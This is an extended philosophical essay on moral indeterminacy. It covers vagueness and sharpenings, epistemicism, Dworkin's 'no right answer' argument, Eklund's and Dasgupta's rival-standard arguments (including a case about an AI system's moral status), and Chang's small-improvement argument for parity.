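# Moral indeterminacy and the choices that reflection may leave open

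## What it means for a moral question to have no answer

Moral indeterminacy occurs when no answer to a moral question is determinately correct. Unlike a question whose answer nobody has found yet, such a question could not be settled by more evidence or a better argument. The idea comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Philosophers who take the idea seriously suspect that it applies to some questions about how to value populations of different sizes, how much minds that run on computers should count, and how much risk to accept for a better result.

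Suppose Ann and Bill have to rank two possible worlds. In the small world, ten million people live at a wellbeing level of 90, on a scale where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. In the large world, ten billion people live at level 10, so their lives are worth living but only modestly happy. Ann and Bill know every fact about both worlds, make no errors in reasoning, and agree that suffering is bad and happiness good. Ann ranks the large world higher because it contains over a hundred times as much total happiness. Bill ranks the small world higher because everyone in it lives much better.

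When a reliable person disagrees with us, that is usually some evidence that we have blundered. *Ideal Disagreement* (2010) describes two thinkers for whom it is no evidence at all. Both are logically omniscient, meaning that they see everything that follows from what they believe, so each can rule out a blunder and trace the dispute to a difference in starting points. Ann and Bill are in the same position, so their disagreement does not give either of them this reason to back down. Their dispute could still have more than one explanation. One of them may be wrong about a moral fact that no argument brings to light. Each may be right by his or her own standard. Or neither ranking may be determinately correct, in which case the question is indeterminate.

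### Uncertainty, disagreement, relativism and incomparability

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which answer to a moral question is correct, on the assumption that one is. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, uses two versions of a case to show how uncertainty differs from indeterminacy. A voter talked to Mary at a party about backing her for party president, and now learns that Fred has much better policies. In the first version, the voter cannot remember whether he promised, so a recording of the evening would help him. In the second, he remembers every word and would learn nothing new from a recording, but the words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly sober enough to bind himself nor clearly too drunk. The voter in the first version is uncertain about an event, but a person can be uncertain in the same way about a moral question, such as whether promises bind absolutely.

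A person can be unsure of the answer to a question without thinking the question indeterminate. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, points out that he is uncertain how much cash is in his wallet but quite confident that the amount is not vague. He suggests that to regard a question as indeterminate, one must also think that inquiry could not resolve it.

People can disagree about a question whether or not it has an answer. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether future people will come to share moral views, gives the example of two people who may argue over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better evidence could end that argument. A question with no answer also need not cause disagreement. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty imagines a one-year-old cat, Cornelius, who is losing interest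 in string. Two people who both think it vague whether Cornelius is a kitten do not agree that he is one, but neither asserts anything that the other denies.

This makes an old inference from moral disagreement look hasty. Sextus Empiricus, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad, and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". One of the two people might be mistaken, and even if their question had no answer, Sextus's conclusion would not follow. As Enoch argues in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, moral realism is an existential thesis, which requires only that there be some objective moral truths and is compatible with a few questions having no answer.

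Moral indeterminacy differs from relativism, the view that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as the standards of a community. For a relativist, eating an animal that died painlessly might be wrong by one community's standards and permissible by another's, in which case each community has an answer. Under indeterminacy, even a community with one agreed set of standards can lack an answer.

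Incomparability is harder to distinguish from indeterminacy. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime France between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. If the options are incomparable, the question "which is better?" has a determinate answer, namely "neither, and they are not equal". If the comparison is indeterminate, even that is unsettled. John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, calls the first case hard incommensurateness and the second soft, and argues that comparisons of goodness only ever show the soft kind. Ruth Chang rejects that view and proposes a fourth relation, parity, beside better, worse and equally good. On all of these accounts the student has no determinately best option, so incomparability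 can leave a choice open too.

### Borderline cases and sharpenings

The most familiar source of indeterminacy is vagueness. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. It is less clear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31. If we increase the time from one second to five minutes in steps of one second, we pass through borderline cases, to which the word "permissible" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

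Such a series creates the sorites paradox. If one more second never turns a permissible diversion into an impermissible one, then 299 steps take us from one second to five minutes, and Darryl may look away the whole time. Rejecting the premise seems to commit us to a last permissible second. Philosophers called epistemicists accept that there is one but say nobody can know which it is. If they are right, Darryl's case involves incurable ignorance but no indeterminacy. Others trace the vagueness to language, in which no cut-off was ever fixed, or to the world itself.

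Broome uses supervaluation to make the idea of a missing answer exact. A sharpening is one permissible way of making an inexact standard exact. A claim is determinately true if it holds on every sharpening, determinately false if it fails on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* describes a case with just two sharpenings, in which speakers never distinguished mass from weight. If an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than an object on earth, it is indeterminate which is "heavier" in their sense. An object with more of both would be determinately heavier.

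Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off for how long Darryl may look away could be drawn at any whole second from 20 to 90, which makes 71 sharpenings. Looking away for 10 seconds is permissible on all of them, and looking away for two minutes is permissible on none. Looking away for 45 seconds is permissible on 46 and impermissible on 25, so whether it is permissible has no determinate answer. The ratio of 46 to 25 is not a probability, because there is no hidden fact that could be more or less likely. Many claims about borderline cases are still determinate. For example, it is true on every sharpening that if 45 seconds is permissible, so is 40.

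This picture has two problems. It makes "There is a last permissible second" determinately true, because each sharpening has one, although no particular second is determinately the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* records the complaint that supervaluationists assert such sentences and then add that they do not really mean there is a sharp threshold. The edges at 20 and 90 are also too neat, since it is usually unclear where the unclear cases begin. These problems are reasons to treat sharpenings as a model of indeterminacy that helps track what stays fixed, and to leave open what indeterminacy ultimately consists in.

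A moral question can lack an answer even when no series of tiny steps is involved. Peterson (2023), in *Moral Indeterminacy and Vagueness*, reserves the word "indeterminacy" for cases that are not vague. On the wider usage, vagueness is one source of indeterminacy among several. The source more relevant to Ann and Bill is the one Williams calls structural, where the indeterminacy arises in how different goods combine into an overall verdict. His example is a person with a bag of goods to give either to a homeless charity or to an arts charity. She may know exactly how much good each gift would do in its own terms, but on Williams's view there is still no fact about how much extra art is worth one person's night off the street.

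A toy formula applies this idea to the two worlds. Let the value of a world be *n*ᵃ × *w*, where *n* is the number of people, *w* is each person's wellbeing level, and *a* sets how much numbers count. With *a* = 1 the formula gives total happiness, which is Ann's measure, and with *a* = 0 population size makes no difference. The large world has 1,000 times as many people at one-ninth of the wellbeing, so it is better exactly when 1,000ᵃ exceeds 9, which happens when *a* is above roughly 0.32. If every value of *a* from 0.1 to 1 is a permissible sharpening, neither ranking is determinately true. If the large population's wellbeing level were 50, the large world would be better on every sharpening, and if it were 0.05, the large world would be worse on every one. The exponent *a* is a free parameter, a quantity in a moral theory that the theory's own arguments do not fix.

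### Reflection and convergence

Unlike Ann and Bill, real people are short of facts and time, and they make reasoning errors. Idealised reflection is reflection by someone who has full information and ample time and makes no reasoning errors. Convergence occurs when idealised reflection leads different people to the same moral views. It is partial if it covers only some questions or only some people.

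The "full information" in idealised reflection has to be non-moral. If it included the moral truths, reflection could never miss one, and the claim that it finds the answers would be empty. For the same reason, the errors have to be ones that we can identify without first knowing which moral view is right. Even then, this account leaves a good deal unspecified, such as how much weight a person should give to firm intuitions against a simple theory. The philosopher Alex Horne considers the problem that a person has several candidate ideal selves, and concludes that the actual self is free to choose which of them to treat as an authority.

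Whether a moral question has an answer is a separate matter from where people end up after reflecting on it, though many people expect answers and convergence to go together. *An Alternative to Relativism* uses "convergentism" for what it takes to be the common-sense picture of moral belief: moral beliefs are true or false, their truth is not relative to anyone, and under ideal conditions we would all converge on it.

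| | Idealised reflection converges | Idealised reflection does not converge |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a determinate answer** | Everyone finds the answer, or everyone makes the same mistake | Some people's reflection misses the answer |
| **There is no determinate answer** | Shared psychology leads everyone to one view, or everyone agrees that the question is open | People end with different views, and none of them is mistaken |

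A moral question may have an answer that reflection misses. *Ideal Disagreement* describes a thinker who starts from the conviction that the badness of pain waxes and wanes with the moon. His beliefs are consistent and he knows all the astronomy, so reflection gives him no reason to change his mind. Most people would still say that he is wrong. Idealising subjectivists, who hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever that person would value after idealised reflection, cannot say that he is wrong about what is valuable for him.

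Agreement on a moral question that has no answer is easier to find, at least outside ideal conditions. Forethought's essay gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, and we can explain that change without a moral fact. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* therefore concludes that a historical trend towards agreement is not enough to support moral realism. Idealised reflection would remove the influence of threats and conformity, but it might well leave a psychology that all humans share. One way to tell whether agreement came from that psychology or from a moral fact, at least in principle, is to see who converges. If humans converged but aliens or AI systems with other starting points did not, a common human inheritance would be a good explanation of the agreement.

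People may also converge on the judgement that a question has no answer. Dougherty asks why ideal judges would not simply do this, as two people soon would in the case of Cornelius. Perhaps they would, but even if everyone agreed that the question has no answer, Darryl would still have to decide whether to pick up his ringing phone. This is a residual choice, meaning one that remains open after idealised reflection has done all it can.

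### The argument in four steps

These pieces fit into an argument about what happens where moral reasoning runs out:

1. Some important moral questions have no determinate answer.
2. Idealised reflection does not close them. People who reflect perfectly still favour different options, or find no ground for favouring any.
3. Something else then closes them, such as the values people started from, a plain decision or a bargain.
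4. Much depends on which way they close.

Step 1 or step 2 can hold without the other, but each may still be evidence about the other. Forethought argues that if there are no objective moral facts, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same values, because resolving inconsistencies and factual disputes is not enough to bring them together. That is plausible, but it covers only the case where there are no objective moral facts at all. Someone who thinks morality is objective but has a few gaps needs a separate argument about how reflection affects people's values on the questions in those gaps.

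Step 3 depends on step 2 and hardly at all on step 1. Suppose Ann is right about the two worlds, but Bill's reflection never leads him to agree. If they must act together, their starting values or a deal between them will settle what they do, just as if no answer existed. Step 1 still affects how we should judge the result, because one of them can be conceding to a mistaken view only if there is an answer. The list in step 3 is also incomplete, because force, chance or competition could settle a question that nobody deliberately decides.

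Step 4 needs support independent of the other three steps. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr (2003) asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". This question has no clear answer, and it is unimportant. When a question without an answer does seem important, it is hard to say how much is at stake, because nobody can measure the stakes by appeal to an answer that does not exist. By Ann's measure, the small world has less than one per cent of the large world's value, so a decision in Bill's favour loses almost all of that value. But on any sharpening with *a* below 0.32, the same decision loses nothing.

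## The view that every moral question has an answer

If the apparent gaps in morality are only gaps in our knowledge, step 1 of the argument is false. There would be a correct ranking of Ann and Bill's two worlds, and a maximum number of seconds that Darryl may look away from his daughter, whether or not anyone could discover them.

### "No right answer" as a moral claim

In *No Right Answer* (1978), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that uncertainty about a question does not imply that it has no right answer. For example, lawyers may never agree whether some exchange of promises made a valid contract, nor historians whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower. Dworkin met the opposite view in law schools. In Carnegie Council's *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), the transcript of a talk on his book of that name, he remarks that law students enjoy announcing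 that no right answer exists and that "it's what the judge had for breakfast".

Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, applies the point to morality. He imagines a dispute about abortion after doctors have found a serious fetal abnormality. One person holds that abortion is forbidden in this case, another that it is mandatory, and a third that it is permissible but not mandatory. The third person sides with neither of the others but still takes a position, because she thinks both are wrong. A fourth person declares that no moral judgement can be true or false. Dworkin thinks the fourth person has also taken a position, because his view, like the third person's, implies that nobody should demand or oppose the abortion on moral grounds. Denying that a moral question has an answer is therefore a moral claim, and it needs moral grounds.

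Dworkin argues that a claim of moral indeterminacy needs a positive reason of its own, namely a reason to think that there are no reasons on either side. Many philosophers instead treat indeterminacy as the default when the arguments run out. Suppose you find the case against abortion convincing in some moods and the case for it convincing in others, and more thought does not help. That alone entitles you to say that you are uncertain. But being uncertain whether a claim is true or false leaves open that it is one or the other, which indeterminacy rules out. So if uncertainty is the default, indeterminacy cannot be the default too.

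The difference between being uncertain about the answer to a moral question and believing it has none matters for what people should do. In Dworkin's example, the Catholic Church holds that even someone who is uncertain whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because abortion would be so terrible if a fetus turned out to be one. This argument cannot persuade anyone who is convinced that the question has no answer, since on that view a fetus could not turn out either to be a person or not to be one.

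Dworkin accepts that some evaluative questions may have no answer. He allows that someone might reasonably think it neither true nor false that Pétrus, an expensive Bordeaux, is a "nobler" wine than a Beaujolais, on the ground that nobility is a quality of music and not of wine. Both the claim and the reason for it would be aesthetic. He also thinks Picasso was a greater artist than Braque and is ready to argue for it, but says he would respond very differently if asked whether Picasso was a greater genius than Beethoven. A suitable reason for finding no answer there might be that we measure artists against the tradition they worked in, and Picasso and Beethoven did not share one.

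So Dworkin's argument shifts the burden of proof but does not by itself fill any gaps. It works against inferring that Ann and Bill's question is open because they cannot persuade each other, but it does not support assuming that the question must be closed. If uncertainty is the default, it should extend to whether there is an answer at all. *Justice for Hedgehogs* gives a reason to expect few gaps by arguing that our values, properly understood, support one another. If liberty and equality seem to conflict, for example, we have probably misunderstood one of them. But this has to be shown value by value, and nobody has yet produced an interpretation of happiness and number that settles how Ann and Bill should trade one against the other.

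The demand for moral grounds also looks too strong in some cases. We can think it indeterminate whether a man with a thinning crown is bald just by knowing that "bald" is vague, without a theory of hair. If "permissible" is vague in the same way, that seems enough reason to think Darryl's 45 seconds are a borderline case. To resist this argument, someone who thinks every moral question has an answer has to address vagueness itself.

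### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that even "bald" has a sharp boundary, though we cannot know where it is. John Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) applies to ethics the version of this view that Timothy Williamson set out in *Vagueness* (1994). On this version, ordinary logic holds in borderline cases. Either it is permissible for Darryl to look away for 45 seconds or it is not, and the sentence "it is permissible" is either true or false. The case is borderline because human beings cannot find out which unaided.

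Williamson explains this ignorance by what Hawthorne calls semantic plasticity. Suppose, to invent a number, that the last permissible second is the 47th. If English speakers had used the word "permissible" slightly differently, it would have expressed a slightly different property, with its boundary at 46 or 48. So someone who correctly believes that the sentence "47 seconds is permissible" is true could easily have been wrong, and a belief that could so easily have been wrong is not knowledge.

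Schoenfield objects that epistemicism makes moral questions depend on the wrong kind of evidence. She imagines Cheryl and her partner agonising over whether it is permissible to abort a fetus at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist gives them data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They study the data overnight, and by morning they know that the abortion is permissible. This is an absurd way to resolve a moral doubt, but Schoenfield thinks epistemicists have to allow it.

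Hawthorne replies that they do not. Williamson accepts that meaning depends on use, but denies that there is any procedure for calculating meaning from use, so Cheryl could have all the data and still not know where the boundary lies. Even if the anthropologist could tell her which property "permissible" expresses, she would still have to work out whether this abortion has it. This answers the worry about the anthropologist, but some of the oddity remains, because Williamson allows that minds far more powerful than ours might know where our boundaries lie. Such a mind would presumably find them partly by studying how Cheryl's neighbours talk.

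A more serious difficulty is that moral words do not seem to be plastic. Gamester notes that when whole communities apply "wrong" to substantially different things, we take them to disagree rather than merely talk past each other. This suggests that the word keeps its reference through large changes in use. If so, Williamson's explanation of our ignorance does not apply to it.

Hawthorne describes another view, which he calls "classical magnets", that would fit these stable words. "Orangutan" picks out a natural kind of animal, and small changes in how we use the word would not make it pick out anything else. Perhaps "permissible" picks out a single, highly natural moral property in the same way. There would still be a last permissible second, and we would fail to detect it much as we fail to see the length of a rod to the nearest nanometre. Hawthorne adds that, on Williamson's account of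 vagueness, "permissible" would then not be vague. Pruss (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from robust moral realism, the view that moral facts are a basic part of reality. He argues that this view requires either a non-classical logic or something that "we might call 'denial of vagueness'", with some moral facts probably beyond human understanding.

Gamester lists Ralph Wedgwood with Dworkin as a sceptic about moral indeterminacy, and Wedgwood titled a 2018 blog post "There Is No Moral Vagueness". His scepticism fits better with reference magnetism than with semantic plasticity, because he has also argued that the role of moral words in our decisions keeps their reference fixed.

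This seems to help less with the larger questions. An epistemicist can say that the exponent *a* in the toy formula for ranking populations has an exact value, perhaps 0.41, which would make Ann right about the two worlds. But semantic plasticity was meant to explain why we cannot tell 47 seconds from 46, and it does not explain why two people who reason perfectly should be unable to tell 0.1 from 1. To explain that, we would need a magnet, and it is hard to see why 0.41 would be a more natural stopping point than 0.4 or 0.5.

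Suppose that such boundaries exist anyway. Darryl's question then has an answer, but idealised reflection does not give people new powers of discrimination, so he would still not know whether he may look away for 45 seconds. A far more capable mind might know, and Hawthorne points out that we could then learn the answer from its testimony, if it had proved reliable on matters we can check. In practice, Darryl is left with a residual choice. Unlike a choice that has no answer, this one carries a risk of doing wrong, so Darryl, like the Church's uncertain believer, has some reason to be careful.

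### Too many moral facts

Reference magnets are supposed to ensure that everyone who uses moral words is talking about the same thing. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks what would follow if that were not so. His target is what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting and valuing over others. This is stronger than the claim that there are moral facts. A community's traffic laws create facts about what is legal, but those facts don't imply that reality favours driving on the left.

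Eklund imagines a community whose words "right", "good" and "ought" play the same part in their lives as ours do in ours. They do what they judge they "ought" to do, and they blame people who do not. But their words apply to different acts. Suppose our "better" tracks total happiness, as Ann's ranking does, while their word, which we can write "better\*", tracks something closer to Bill's ranking. It would then be true that the large world is better and also true that the small world is better\*. Neither community would be making a mistake, but we would create the large world and they would create the small one.

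The question of which community has the right concepts is difficult to state. If we ask which words people *ought* to use, the answer may well be ours, but if they ask which words people *ought\** to use, the answer may equally well be theirs. The ardent realist wants to say that reality makes one community's concepts the right ones, but the facts about what we ought to do and the facts about what we ought\* to do are all parts of reality. The trouble therefore comes from having too many facts, and the choice between the two vocabularies would remain even if every question in either had a determinate answer.

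Justin Clarke-Doane draws a parallel with mathematics in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line, while in hyperbolic geometry there are infinitely many. People once asked which claim was true. As a matter of pure mathematics, that question now looks misguided because each claim is true of its own kind of space, though which kind we live in is a question for physics. Some philosophers take the same view of the foundations of mathematics as a whole. They hold that every consistent theory of sets describes some universe of sets, so there is no further question about which theory is true. Others hold that there is one true universe of sets.

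Suppose that the first group is right, and that morality is similar. Then there are facts about what is good and also facts about what is good\*, and we can know all of them. A mathematician in this position can study both geometries, but someone who has to create one of two worlds must still choose between them. Clarke-Doane concludes that what to do is not a question of fact, since it stays open even when we know all the facts.

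The parallel is weaker in one respect. Mathematical pluralists have a reason to treat rival theories as equals, because consistency seems to be all we can ask of a theory in pure mathematics. Moral theories need more than consistency. The view that the badness of pain varies with the moon is consistent, but hardly anyone thinks it is as good as its rivals. Any way of sorting acts into two groups gives us a property. A realist can grant that there are countless properties of this kind and still deny that more than one of them is a moral standard.

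### Dasgupta's question about Hal

Shamik Dasgupta applies this kind of argument to AI, using the example of a system called Hal. The question is whether Hal has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. The details here are invented. Suppose that anything that can feel pleasure or pain has moral status, and that Hal can feel them. Then Hal has moral status.

A second standard, "shmoral status", belongs only to living organisms that can feel pleasure or pain, so Hal does not have it. We can imagine people who treat shmoral status as we treat moral status. They protect whatever has it, and would switch Hal off without hesitation. They need not be wrong about any fact. They agree that Hal feels pain and has what we call moral status, but they do not organise their lives around moral status.

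Someone who knows all this can still ask, "Which standard shall I use?" Telling her that Hal has moral status does not help, because she already knows that. Adding that she morally ought to use the moral standard does not help either, because she equally shmorally ought to use the other. Nor would a closer study of Hal's circuits, since users of the two standards agree about the circuits. Each fact that seems to settle the matter has a counterpart for the other standard. Dasgupta concludes that her question calls for a decision rather than a further fact.

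Much depends on whether the two standards really are counterparts. We can invent a rival standard for anything. A philosopher could define "shmevidence", which supports whatever we would like to be true, and ask whether to form beliefs by evidence or by shmevidence. If the mere possibility of a rival shows that a question calls for a decision rather than a discovery, then even the question of what to believe about the weather calls for a decision. Some philosophers accept that result, while others think it shows that the argument proves too much. Either way, most invented rivals create no practical problem because nobody is tempted to use them. Hal's case is harder because many people may be drawn to a standard that favours living things, just as Bill is drawn to his ranking of the two worlds.

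### Theories that agree on every verdict

Two moral theories can also be rivals even if they give the same verdict on every act. Marius Baumann calls this moral underdetermination, by analogy with scientific theories that fit all the same observations. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a chapter of his Cambridge book on the subject, he considers the technique of consequentialising. Suppose one theory says that you must not kill one person even to stop two other people from each killing someone. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, can match this rule by saying that, from your standpoint, an outcome in which you kill is worse than one in which two other people do. Both theories forbid the killing, but they give different explanations of why it is wrong.

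Robert Nozick dismissed moves like this as gimmicky. Paul Hurley complains that the ranking of outcomes becomes "an explanatory fifth wheel", because the consequentialist must take the verdicts from the rival theory before he can build a ranking to match them. Baumann answers that this is a fact about how people find the theory, and that someone could have reached the same ranking independently by adjusting her judgements about outcomes and about acts until they fitted together. He concedes that such a simple and powerful recipe will look too good to be true until there are examples that do not depend on it. His best example is Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, which argues that the most defensible versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism agree about which acts are wrong. Baumann admits that this is a single example, confined to three traditions and one version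 of each.

If Parfit is right, Kantians and rule consequentialists may never find out which of them has the correct explanation, and the question may not even have an answer. But they would always agree on what to do, so their disagreement would leave no choice of action open.

Underdetermination has practical effects only when theories give the same verdicts on the cases we have already judged and different verdicts on new ones. This happens with the toy formula. A larger population that is also better off ranks higher whether *a* is 0.2 or 0.9, so we cannot use our confident judgements about such cases to choose between the two values. But the large world ranks above the small one when *a* is 0.9 and below it when *a* is 0.2.

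### Can reality single out one standard?

A realist can answer Eklund by denying that his second community is possible, and Wedgwood's theory of moral words suggests how. On this theory, "ought" gets its meaning from its role in deciding what to do. Someone who judges that she ought to do something thereby commits herself to intending to do it, and the word refers to whatever property makes such intentions correct. If Eklund's other community has a word with the same role, that word must refer to the same property. The two communities then disagree about the same subject, and at least one is wrong. Eklund himself explores the idea that a word's role fixes its reference, as the ardent realist's best hope.

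This would explain why we take people with very different moral views to be disagreeing with us, but it may not select a single standard. The role of "ought" is to guide action, and a person can follow Ann's standard as smoothly as Bill's. To select one, the theory relies on the notion of a *correct* intention, and Eklund's problem then arises again for "correct" and "correct\*". The role might also fit several properties equally well, in which case "ought" would again be indeterminate. Hawthorne discusses a similar suggestion of Dougherty's, that several equally natural properties lie close together and nothing selects one of them.

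Realists can also say that some standards are objectively privileged, whatever anyone uses them for. The usual comparison is with Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if we examine it before some future date and find it to be green, or if we don't examine it before then and it is blue. We can describe the world in terms of grue, but many philosophers think this would be a bad description, because green things share a real similarity and grue things do not. Perhaps shmoral status, like grue, doesn't mark a real similarity.

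If some standards are privileged, we need a way to tell which ones. Simplicity is the obvious guide, but it favours an exponent of 0 or 1 over 0.41, which leaves at least two candidates. We also need to know why a privileged standard should have any authority over us. In *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018), Dasgupta raises a similar question about natural properties, asking why it should matter whether we think in terms of the properties philosophers call natural. Someone who has decided to protect only living things could learn that her standard is the grue-like one and reasonably ask why she should mind.

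The realist's most promising reply is that Dasgupta expects too much of facts. We still have to decide what to do once we know the facts, and a standard can be privileged even if someone who knows this ignores it, much as people ignore good evidence. This reply defends the claim that one standard is privileged but does not identify which one, so Ann and Bill could both accept it and still rank the two worlds differently.

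## The view that objective morality has gaps

Moral realism does not require every moral question to have an answer. Russ Shafer-Landau, whom Dougherty (2013) quotes in *Vague Value*, takes realism to be the view that moral truths hold independently of anyone's perspective. Someone who accepts this can still hold that, whatever anyone thinks, Darryl may look away from his daughter for one second but not for five minutes, and that there is no fact about whether he may look away for 45 seconds.

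Moral realists have long appealed to borderline cases. Dougherty traces this to Samuel Clarke, who wrote in 1704–5 that the difference between right and wrong is so plain that only stupidity or corruption could make anyone doubt it. To explain why decent people still get confused, Clarke compared right and wrong to two colours that blend so gradually that even a skilful eye cannot find the boundary. He thought such cases were rare, and he seems to have attributed the confusion to ignorance of where the boundary lies.

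Shafer-Landau argued more boldly in 1994 that if a moral question is vague, we should not expect people to agree on an answer, so their failure to agree is no evidence against realism. He accepted that ideal judges might all call such a case borderline, like the two people considering Cornelius, and so have no real disagreement. In 1995 he defended realism about moral properties with indeterminate extensions, meaning that some acts neither determinately have the property nor determinately lack it.

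This defence works better for Darryl than for Ann and Bill, who do disagree, since each asserts a ranking that the other denies. If their question has no answer, both are too confident, and the realist still has to explain why perfect reasoning did not correct their overconfidence.

### Inexact words or an inexact world

On a semantic account, moral vagueness is like the vagueness of "red". A cross between a Red Delicious apple and a Cox's Orange Pippin produced an apple of a colour between the two. Schoenfield points out that nobody worries about whether such an apple is red. We never settled exactly which shades "red" covers, and we could settle it tomorrow if we wanted to. Similarly, on this account, our use of "permissible" does not determine which of several exact properties the word refers to, so some sentences containing it are neither true nor false.

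On a worldly account, morality itself is vague. Schoenfield uses a test from Elizabeth Barnes, under which vagueness is worldly if it would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language, one with exactly the predicates needed to describe reality at its most basic level. The vagueness of "red" presumably would not remain, but Schoenfield argues that the vagueness of "permissible" would, at least if robust moral realism is true and moral facts are a basic part of reality.

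Her argument uses an imaginary community called Liberal, whose members apply "permissible" slightly more freely than we do. She supposes that they unhesitatingly call a 50-second diversion permissible and that we unhesitatingly call it impermissible. The question is whether their claim is true.

If small changes in usage shift what "permissible" refers to, Cheryl could learn whether her abortion is permissible from a linguistic anthropologist's data. This result is absurd, and Schoenfield raises the same objection to epistemicism.

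If the Liberals speak falsely, something other than usage fixes what "permissible" refers to, such as a reference magnet or the word's role in deciding what to do. If that selects a single exact property, the word is not vague. Suppose instead that eleven properties are equally good candidates, with cut-offs at each second from 30 to 40. If a community could narrow the range by never calling anything over 35 seconds permissible, usage would again be changing what the word refers to, and the anthropologist's problem would return. If no community could narrow it, the word would stay vague even among people who agreed without hesitation about every case. It is hard to see what improvement in their language would remove that vagueness, and Schoenfield concludes that its source is the world.

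One can resist the first half of this argument. If Cheryl's case is borderline, the data will show only that her community's usage leaves it open, and she will learn nothing about what to do. But the oddity remains for determinate cases close to the borderline, where the data would settle a question that had seemed open to her. Wen goes further and offers a shifty semantic account designed to suit a minimal moral realism. That account may well be coherent, but Schoenfield's argument was not aimed at minimal realists.

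Schoenfield admits that the second half of her argument works only by elimination and offers no direct support for worldly vagueness, which David Lewis and others have rejected. Someone who agrees with Lewis can accept her reasoning but reject one of its premises, either robust realism or moral vagueness. The argument may also extend beyond morality, because "conscious" and "person" seem as stable as "permissible" and at least as vague.

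Either account would mean that Ann and Bill's question has no determinate answer. If the gap comes from our words, a community with different words might have no gap there, or might have one somewhere else. If it comes from moral reality, aliens who reasoned perfectly would find the same gap, and agreeing on how to use "better" would not close it.

### Schiffer's claim that no moral statement is determinately true

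Stephen Schiffer's *Moral Realism and Indeterminacy* (2003) applies his general theory of indeterminacy to moral talk and concludes that no substantive moral proposition has a determinate truth value, not even the proposition that torturing children for fun is wrong. His view differs from nihilism, which holds that all such propositions are false. He thinks moral realism itself is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

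In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) doubts Schiffer's view that moral questions are like ordinary cases of vagueness. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can stipulate an answer and lose nothing, but we cannot settle whether abortion is wrong that way.

Schiffer's conclusion is also too strong to help much with the argument about residual choices, which depends on a contrast between questions that have answers and questions that do not. On the sharpenings view, torture is wrong on every permissible sharpening, while the ranking of Ann and Bill's worlds varies from one to another. If both are indeterminate, as Schiffer concludes, we can no longer use indeterminacy to identify the choices that reflection would leave open. Reflective people would presumably still agree about torture, and we would need another explanation for why they do not agree about populations.

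### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for gaps begins with two options that are hard to compare, rather than with a vague word. Versions of it for preferences go back to the 1950s, and Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong brought it into moral philosophy in the 1980s. Chang gives the example of a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better as a career. In the next step of the argument, the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000.

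1. Neither the legal career nor the philosophical career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

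Steps 1 and 5 together imply that none of the three usual relations (better than, worse than and equal to) holds between the two careers.

An obvious objection is that one career may be slightly better than the other and we cannot tell. Chang answers with an example. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. It would be strange to insist that one of the drinks tastes better to you without your knowing it.

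She also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on judging any particular pair. At a low enough salary, the legal career is clearly worse than philosophy, and at a high enough salary it is clearly better. She assumes that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, so there must be a salary in between at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were exactly equal at that salary, fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better. Those two salaries differ by one dollar, which contradicts the assumption.

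The dollar version of the argument is less secure than the coffee version, because "one dollar never makes the difference" closely resembles "one more second never makes the difference", which led to paradox in Darryl's case. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness in this way, and much of the later debate is about whether she is right.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz explains this by saying that the two careers are incomparable. He thinks the mark of incomparability is that a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice between them. As Andersson and Herlitz explain, he also thinks that refusing to compare certain things is part of having certain relationships. Someone prepared to trade time with a spouse for money would not have quite the same marriage. This gives Ann and Bill no reason to stop comparing populations, even if it is true of marriages.

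Chang agrees with Raz that none of the three relations holds but denies that the careers are incomparable. Her chaining argument starts with Mozart and a dreadful sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative, so the two can be compared. Chang thinks that slightly improving Talentlessi in one respect cannot make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Enough of these improvements turn Talentlessi into Michelangelo, who must therefore be comparable with Mozart. Suppose, though, that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that a small improvement to one would not make him the more creative. Then they are not equally creative either, so they must be related in a fourth way, which Chang calls parity.

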